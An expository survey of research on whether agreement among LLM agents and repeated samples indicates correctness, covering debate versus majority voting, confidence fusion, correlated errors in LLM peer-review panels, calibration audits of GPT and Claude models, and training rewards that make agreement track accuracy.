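Agents often end up more accurate after debating than they were before. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found, across seven language benchmarks, that a majority vote without any discussion accounted for most of the improvement usually attributed to debate.

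They explain this with the Dirichlet-compound-multinomial model, which works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an agent's urn holds seven red balls for the right answer and three blue ones for a wrong answer, so the agent gives the right answer with probability 0.7. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds a ball of the matching colour. A right answer raises the probability to 8/11, or about 0.73, and a wrong one lowers it to 7/11, or about 0.64.

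If the peer is also right 70% of the time, these changes balance. For an urn with $n$ balls, of which a fraction $p_t$ are red, the expected fraction after the next answer is

$$E[p_{t+1}] = \frac{n p_t + p_t}{n+1} = p_t$$

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Some debates strengthen an agent's belief in the right answer and others weaken it, but on average the belief does not change. Choi and colleagues report that the beliefs of real debating agents behaved much the same way.

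The theorem concerns the average belief, so agreement can still rise. As an extreme case, suppose five agents are each independently right with probability 0.7, and a randomly chosen agent repeatedly replaces its answer with a random peer's until all five agree. The expected share of right answers stays at 0.7 throughout. Once the agents agree, the share is either 0 or 1, so the unanimous answer is right 70% of the time. A vote before the discussion would have been right 84% of the time. The agents in Choi and colleagues' model keep some of their original belief, so the effect is milder, but they also tend to converge without learning anything on average.

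The experiments of Huang and colleagues only partly support this account. In their debates, individual agents became 2.8 to 7.4 percentage points more accurate, depending on the benchmark, which is inconsistent with a strict martingale. But the accuracy of the majority answer changed much less from one communication pattern to another. One would expect this if dissenters mostly join majorities that are already right, because each switch raises the agents' average accuracy without changing the panel's answer.

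In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) similarly found that none of the five debate methods they tested on nine benchmarks consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies, even when given more computing power.

The main objection to the urn model is that agents in a debate can exchange reasons as well as answers. The model counts a peer's answer the same whether it comes with a sound proof or no argument at all. A real agent may be able to check an argument it could not have found alone, in which case its belief in the right answer should rise on average. Choi and colleagues also analyse a more general version of their model in which the expected belief can change during the debate.

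Evidence from debates that do exchange reasoning is mixed. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, had pairs of models answer alone, read each other's explanations and answer again. They measured accuracy by weighted F1, which takes account of how well a model does on each class of answer, and compared each debate with the better agent working alone. Their benchmarks were college-level MMLU questions, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), two tests of recognizing a writer's stance (VAST and EZStance) and one of detecting hate speech (HatEval). The table gives the average change in percentage points:

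| | MMLU | BoolQ | VAST | EZStance | HatEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always debate | +4.4 | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 |
| Debate only after disagreement | +3.1 | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.6 | +4.8 |

Debate helped on academic questions, where an agent can often check an explanation, and hurt on the other four tests, several of which involve more ambiguous judgments. The second row indicates that most of the loss came from discussing questions on which the two agents agreed from the start, since the two procedures differ only on those questions.

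### Confidence from several rounds of answers

*Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to improve confidence scores directly through discussion. Its method, Collaborative Calibration, has two stages. In the first, agents with different skills, such as writing programs or searching for facts, answer the question and state their confidence. The method groups equivalent answers.

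In the second stage, new agents receive these answers in proportion to their popularity, and each argues for its assigned answer. The agents rate one another's arguments, and a search tool can check factual premises. Each agent then reads one argument for its answer and one against, votes again, and states a new confidence. The system returns the majority answer with the average of the final confidences.

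With six agents, mostly built on GPT-3.5, this method gave the lowest ECE on four of six tasks. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, its ECE was 0.026, against 0.052 for a method that combined stated confidence with agreement among six samples. But the six-sample method had a better Brier score on four of the six tasks, including AmbigQA (0.098 against 0.126). The search and programming tools may explain part of the improvement, so it is hard to tell how much the deliberation contributed.

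Huang and colleagues later tested Collaborative Calibration, which had a mean ECE of 22.5% and an AUROC of 71.7%. Raw vote share did better on both, with 18.0% and 72.8%. However, their version of Collaborative Calibration used a single model, which they told to imagine several experts deliberating and then give a probability, so the result doesn't show how a real exchange among agents would have performed.

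Elahi and colleagues keep the answers from before and after the debate and calculate a confidence from both. This is useful for a panel of two, whose vote share can only be 0.5 or 1. Their main method, confidence-gated fusion, has four steps:

1. Rescale each agent's confidence on labelled questions, both before and after the debate.
2. For each agent, keep the first answer unless the debate raised its confidence by more than a fitted threshold.
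3. Convert the two remaining confidences to log-odds, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. If the agents agree, add the log-odds. If they disagree, choose the more confident agent's answer and subtract the smaller value from the larger.
4. Multiply the result by a discount $w$ between 0 and 1, and turn it back into a probability.

When the agents agree, the final confidence is

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w(\ell_1+\ell_2)}}$$

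With $w = 1$, the formula treats the agents as independent, so two agents that agree with a confidence of 0.8 each give a combined confidence of 0.94. With $w = 0.5$, the combined confidence is 0.80, the same as for one agent alone.

Elahi and colleagues fitted the discount to 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using two versions of the method and two ways of measuring each agent's confidence. The discount was below 1 in 118 of the 120 cases, with a median of 0.65. At that median, two agents that give the same answer with a confidence of 0.8 each have a combined confidence of 0.86, and two equally confident agents count as 1.3 agents.

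The discount nearly halved the mean expected calibration error, from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence came from the probability a model assigned to its own words, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the model stated its confidence. The ranking of the answers hardly changed, as with Platt scaling.

Communication does not explain all of the missing 0.7 of an agent, because the agents would share some errors even if they never talked. The second step may also favour answers whose confidence rose by chance, and the discount would correct for that too.

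When confidence came from word probabilities, the fused scores ranked answers better than a single agent's post-debate confidence in 27 of the 30 pairs. The single agent's rescaled confidence was better calibrated, with a mean ECE of about 0.03, compared with 0.05 for the fused scores. But the fused scores had the better mean Brier score (0.206 against 0.221), because they separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

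Most of this gain seems to come from combining two agents, not from their debate. Elahi and colleagues also fused the confidences from before the debate, without using the later answers. Their figures show little difference, although they describe this version as substantially less effective. Using the debate improved the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage by a median of 0.08 percentage points with word probabilities and 0.45 points with stated confidence. Skipping the fusion and keeping the gated answer with the higher confidence lowered the area by 4.1 and 2.1 points. This fits Choi and colleagues' argument that aggregation accounts for most of the gain.

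### Reviewers that converge

Peer review is a demanding test of discussion among agents because reviewers write long assessments and can learn from one another. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) studied panels of up to eight language models from different families, using 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The study followed the models through four stages: independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, discussion among the reviewers and the final decision by an area chair, who oversees the reviewers. It compared the results at each stage with what the human participants had recorded.

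Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as human reviewers' scores agree with one another. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. The eight models' combined reviews also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

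Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings grew closer together but no more consistent with human ratings. Someone who looked only at the spread of the scores would have become more confident in a panel that had not improved. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a similar result in people, from an experiment on grant review in which reviewers on the same panel agreed more after discussion, while different panels agreed less.

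The shared errors also affected final decisions. In a separate experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read reviews by other models, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. For one paper that the conference had rejected, all nine recommended acceptance after reading the model reviews, but most recommended rejection after reading the human reviews.

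This comparison somewhat favours the human reviews, since the conference based its decision on them. The study also measures agreement with human judgment, and human reviewers can be wrong. Its main count of missed weaknesses leaves out valid problems that only the models noticed. The greater correlation among the models' errors is harder to dismiss, though it also depends on treating human scores as the standard.

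Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, which included using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed, and discouraging them from conforming. None made the reviewers' judgments independent again while improving the panel's scores.

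## Whether agreement means more or less as models improve

Better models might make shared errors less of a problem, since agents that seldom make mistakes will seldom agree on one. But some researchers expect models' answers to become uniform faster than they become correct, which would make agreement less informative. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, which is some evidence for this.

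Both expectations can come true at once. Suppose two agents with the same error rate $e$ and error correlation $\varphi$ answer two-option questions. Gorbett and colleagues calculate what fraction of one agent's errors the other exposes by disagreeing, which in this case comes to $(1-e)(1-\varphi)$. The table compares a weaker pair with a stronger pair whose errors are more correlated:

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
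|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each agent | 30% | 10% |
| Error correlation | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both wrong | 15% | 6% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 78% | 93% |
| Errors exposed by disagreement | 49% | 36% |

When the stronger pair agrees, its answer deserves more trust, but a smaller share of its mistakes show up as disagreement. If the error rate had fallen only to 20%, a correlation above 0.7 would have made joint errors more common than before.

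### The errors that remain

Increasing a model's size seems to reduce its inconsistent errors first. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Whenever a model's main answer was wrong, they drew 15 more samples and checked whether all of them repeated the mistake. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while errors that all 15 samples repeated stayed about as common or increased slightly.

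On these repeated errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54. A low score is nearly guaranteed by definition, because samples that all agree get the highest possible confidence, so a correct answer can at best tie with a repeated error. A second model was more useful, since Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated an error.

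*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that small models gave the same answer in all five samples on 35–45% of law school admission test questions, while leading models did so on 89–95%. When a leading model missed a question, it typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. Compared with taking GPT-5's first answer, voting corrected 18 of 1,037 answers and replaced no right answers with wrong ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model, voting corrected 98 answers and replaced 58 right answers with wrong ones.

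Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial exam questions and calculations from financial tables. They changed each question in three ways, for example by rewording it or reordering its options, and scored how consistent the four answers were. Over 23,170 such tests, the original answer was wrong 8.7% of the time:

| Consistency | Share of tests | Wrong | Share of all errors |
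|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 90% | 5.8% | 60% |
| Below 0.8 | 10% | 34% | 40% |

Consistency is a useful signal here, since a third of the inconsistent answers were wrong, but reviewing only those answers would miss 60% of all errors. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because nearly all the consistent errors had perfect consistency. Adding the other model would catch some of them, but both models were consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, about 3.5 times as many as Zhang, Gondara and Novikova expected if errors were independent.

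### An audit of 265,000 answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), the largest direct test of agreement as confidence, reports less favourable results. In the study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The 265,000 samples cover GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, and AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant compared two conditions on the same questions: nano and mini, mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, or mini and the full GPT-4.1.

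Agreement, measured as vote share, always had a positive but modest correlation with whether the majority answer was right. The rank correlation ran from 0.20 to 0.59 across the twelve combinations of condition and benchmark. The GPQA results were:

| Compared conditions | Majority right | Mean agreement | ECE | Agreement of 80% or more | Wrong among these | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
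| Nano | 40% | 0.76 | 0.36 | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| Mini | 51% | 0.83 | 0.33 | 67% | 43% | 0.30 |
| | | | | | | |
| Mini, direct answer | 52% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 59% | 39% | 0.26 |
| Mini, step by step | 58% | 0.79 | 0.22 | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| | | | | | | |
| Mini | 52% | 0.82 | 0.30 | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 0.89 | 0.41 | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the GPQA entries, and its majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. Its ECE of 0.41 equals the gap between its mean agreement and its accuracy, so nearly all of its calibration error is overconfidence. Agreement was also worse at separating correct from incorrect answers for GPT-4.1 than for mini. Its correlation with correctness was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for mini, which correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.6 and 0.7. On AIME, the correlation fell from 0.52 for mini to 0.31 for GPT-4.1.

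GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate than mini on these questions, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when accuracy improves, though Ding presents this as a failure of the most advanced model in the family. In all three GPQA comparisons, the more accurate condition had lower ECE, higher rank correlation and fewer errors among its high-agreement answers. The results are better evidence that a larger or more expensive model can be more consistent without being right more often.

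Results from weaker models fit this reading. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. When at least 75% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples agreed, the leading answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when less than half agreed. For Llama-3-8B, which was barely better than chance on this test, the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, so higher agreement did not indicate higher accuracy.

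Many of the errors in Ding's data also recurred when different people ran the same model. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every participant who ran the question got a confident wrong answer. More samples would not have exposed these errors, though Ding notes that a few questions may have ambiguous or incorrect answer keys.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once the samples reached a consensus cut the number of samples by 60% with no loss of accuracy. Passing GPQA questions with low agreement to a larger model gave an accuracy of at most 36%, compared with 40% from always using mini.

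The audit is limited mostly to one family of models, which newer ones have since surpassed, and it measures agreement among repeated samples of one model rather than among different agents. Participants also wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding later repeated the comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions with fixed versions and 20 samples each. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement (0.89 against 0.82) and higher ECE (0.41 against 0.34). With so few questions, the difference in ECE could easily be due to chance.

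### Agreement on a letter

Sampled answers to a multiple-choice question can also agree because the model is biased toward certain option positions. If the options appear in the same order every time, a bias toward C adds votes to whichever answer is listed there.

Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by comparing the original answer order with two random reorderings. Mini's majority vote picked the same answer text under all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did so on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, although D was the right answer to a quarter of the questions in the original order.

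After the reordering, Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. Avoiding D doesn't obviously explain such a drop, since D was no more likely to be right in the new orders. The uncertainty ranges for Mini's accuracy before and after overlap, so some of its drop may be due to chance.

A simple precaution is to give each agent the options in a different order and count votes for the text of an answer instead of its letter. If the agents favored a particular position, their votes would then spread over several answers and agreement would fall. Ding didn't test this as a way to improve calibration. Reordering also wouldn't help with errors like those of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which often gave the same wrong answer however the options were arranged.

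### Shared mistakes across companies

Ding also ran a small, exploratory check on three of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. The largest, Opus 4.7, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers and had an ECE of 0.24, compared with 0.35 for Opus. Sonnet was also slightly more accurate overall (63% against 58%), but that is a difference of only two or three answers.

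When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both missed a question, they often chose the same wrong option:

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain letters. The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Unusually tempting wrong options may explain part of the excess, as with Kim and colleagues' figures. Either way, a model from a second company would have agreed with many of GPT-4.1's wrong answers.

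### What reasoning changes

Ding's audit doesn't cover the many newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Comparing these models with older ones is difficult because they differ in many other ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics and multiple-choice problems eight times in each mode.

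With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, for both models and on all five benchmarks. For the 32B model, the chance of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500 and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems with at least two wrong answers in each mode.

Reasoning also made errors much rarer. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Yet agreement became slightly worse at ranking the answers:

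| AUROC of agreement | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| 8B, other benchmarks | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| 32B, other benchmarks | 0.893 | 0.830 |

This resembles the result for the stronger pair of agents above, which made fewer errors but exposed a smaller share of them. The decline is modest and didn't appear on every benchmark. Althoubi doesn't report the ECE of agreement, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning made vote share better or worse calibrated.

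A related result suggests that operators should recheck calibration whenever they change models. Althoubi fitted a formula that combines agreement with five other signals. When fitted on Google's Gemma models and applied to the Olmo models, the formula had an ECE of 0.343, compared with 0.097 when fitted on Olmo. Such transfers usually harmed its ranking of answers much less than its calibration.

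No published study appears to have tested agreement as a measure of confidence on the strongest reasoning models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from the financial questions given to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and from Ding's 48 questions for Opus 4.7. Cost is one obstacle to such tests. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models through paid online services, but one was unavailable and the other two often used up their output limit before answering.

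Studies of newer models have measured stated confidence instead of vote agreement, with mixed results. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ECE fell from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.096 for Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models from six companies, including GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5, stated confidence was at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of wrong answers. Neither result shows how these models vote, since a model's answer can change from one run to the next even when its stated confidence is high.

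### Measuring agreement when errors are rare

Agreement becomes harder to evaluate as accuracy approaches 100%. In Jiang's experiment on ARC-Challenge, 96% accuracy left only about 20 errors, so each error accounted for about a twentieth of the AUROC. The 95% interval for the AUROC of vote share was 0.70 to 0.88, which ranges from mediocre to very good. On MMLU, where errors were more common, the interval was less than half as wide. Collecting 100 errors would take 2,500 questions at 96% accuracy and 10,000 at 99%.

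Ties add to the difficulty. Claude Opus 4's majority answer was right on 74 of 77 questions in one official LSAT, and its five samples were unanimous on 73. If the three errors were all unanimous, as *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* indicates, then 70 right answers have the same confidence as the errors and four have lower confidence. The AUROC would be 0.47, slightly worse than chance, even though 96% of the unanimous answers were right. The ECE would be only 0.05 or 0.06.

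High accuracy can also make a useless confidence score look good. On ARC-Challenge, assigning a confidence of 1.00 to every answer would do better than vote share on both ECE (0.04 against 0.089) and Brier score (0.04 against 0.056).

Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as models improve. If the key is wrong on 1% of questions and a panel appears to be wrong on 4%, up to a quarter of its apparent errors may be right answers. Good agents would often be unanimous on those questions, which would make agreement look less reliable than it is.

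For weak models, lucky guesses create a different problem. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses evenly among $M$ options on the rest. If its accuracy is $a$, it knows a fraction $k$ of the answers:

$$k = \frac{a-1/M}{1-1/M}$$

Lucky guesses look just like unlucky ones, so even an ideal confidence score can only tie them. Althoubi shows that the AUROC can't exceed

$$\frac{k}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-k}{aM}$$

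Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the four-option GPQA questions. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses, and the limit on AUROC is 0.735. The observed AUROC of 0.605 is therefore less poor than it looks. The limit is 0.98 for a model with 90% accuracy, so AUROC can rise as models improve simply because they guess less often.

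### Training agreement to track correctness

Ding suggests that GPT-4.1's overconfidence may come from post-training, which can concentrate a model's answers without making them more accurate. That would fit Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are usually well calibrated but instruction-tuned models often aren't. The effect seems to depend on the kind of training, though. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on example answers restored calibration in a model that reinforcement learning had made overconfident. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, a model's confidence was uninformative at the start of its reasoning, but confidence across the whole reasoning clearly separated right from wrong. Both of these papers measured a single model's confidence, not votes.

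Yu and colleagues train the agreement itself. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward, samples eight answers to each question and rewards every answer in two ways. Let $Q_j$ be 1 if answer $j$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat p_j$ be the fraction of the other answers that agree with it. The total reward is

$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda\bigl[Q_j\hat p_j + (1-Q_j)(1-\hat p_j)\bigr]$$

Right answers earn more when they agree with the others, and wrong answers earn more when they differ. Suppose five of the eight answers are right and agree, two share the same mistake, and one makes a different mistake. With $\lambda = 1$, the rewards are:

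| Answer | Correctness alone | With agreement reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1.57 |
| Shared mistake | 0 | 0.86 |
| Isolated mistake | 0 | 1.00 |

Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. A reward for correctness alone discourages all three mistakes equally, whereas the combined reward discourages the shared mistake most.

If one answer is right and seven are wrong in different ways, the agreement reward gives the right answer nothing and each wrong answer the maximum. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on this reward alone, its accuracy fell to about 3%. They therefore start with $\lambda$ at 0.8, so that a lone right answer still earns the most, and raise it to 1.2 as right answers become more common.

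They trained five models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and tested them on HotpotQA and three other question-answering datasets. Confidence came from the semantic entropy of 16 samples. The averages over the four datasets were:

| | ECE: original | Correctness only | With agreement reward | AUROC: original | Correctness only | With agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
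| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.149 | 0.759 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.130 | 0.802 | 0.806 | 0.831 |

Training on correctness alone barely changed the average calibration error, while adding the agreement reward reduced it by a third to a half or more. The improvement in AUROC matters more, because rescaling could have lowered the ECE without retraining. Yu and colleagues partly showed this by using labelled questions to fit a classifier to each 7- or 8-billion-parameter model's samples. The original Llama then had an ECE of 0.029 and the retrained one 0.031. But the retrained Llama still had the higher AUROC, 0.79 against 0.75, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.82 after retraining against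 0.70 before, so the training had made the samples themselves more informative.

On average, models trained with the agreement reward were at most two percentage points less accurate than those trained on correctness alone. The gap was larger for Llama on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose from 19% to 27% with the agreement reward and to 31% without it. For Qwen3-14B, Yu and colleagues had to reduce $\lambda$ because the usual values lowered accuracy.

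The benefit also depends on the task. When Qwen2.5-7B could read the relevant passages before answering, reinforcement learning on correctness alone cut the average ECE over three datasets from 0.141 to 0.094, and the agreement reward lowered it only a little further, to 0.085.

These results show that post-training doesn't have to make agreement less informative, at least for short factual answers, but they don't show that the method would work for a panel of different models. The reward discourages a model from repeating its own mistakes, but two models trained separately could still give the same wrong answer. Preventing that would probably require rewarding the models for disagreeing with each other when they are wrong, which Yu and colleagues did not try.
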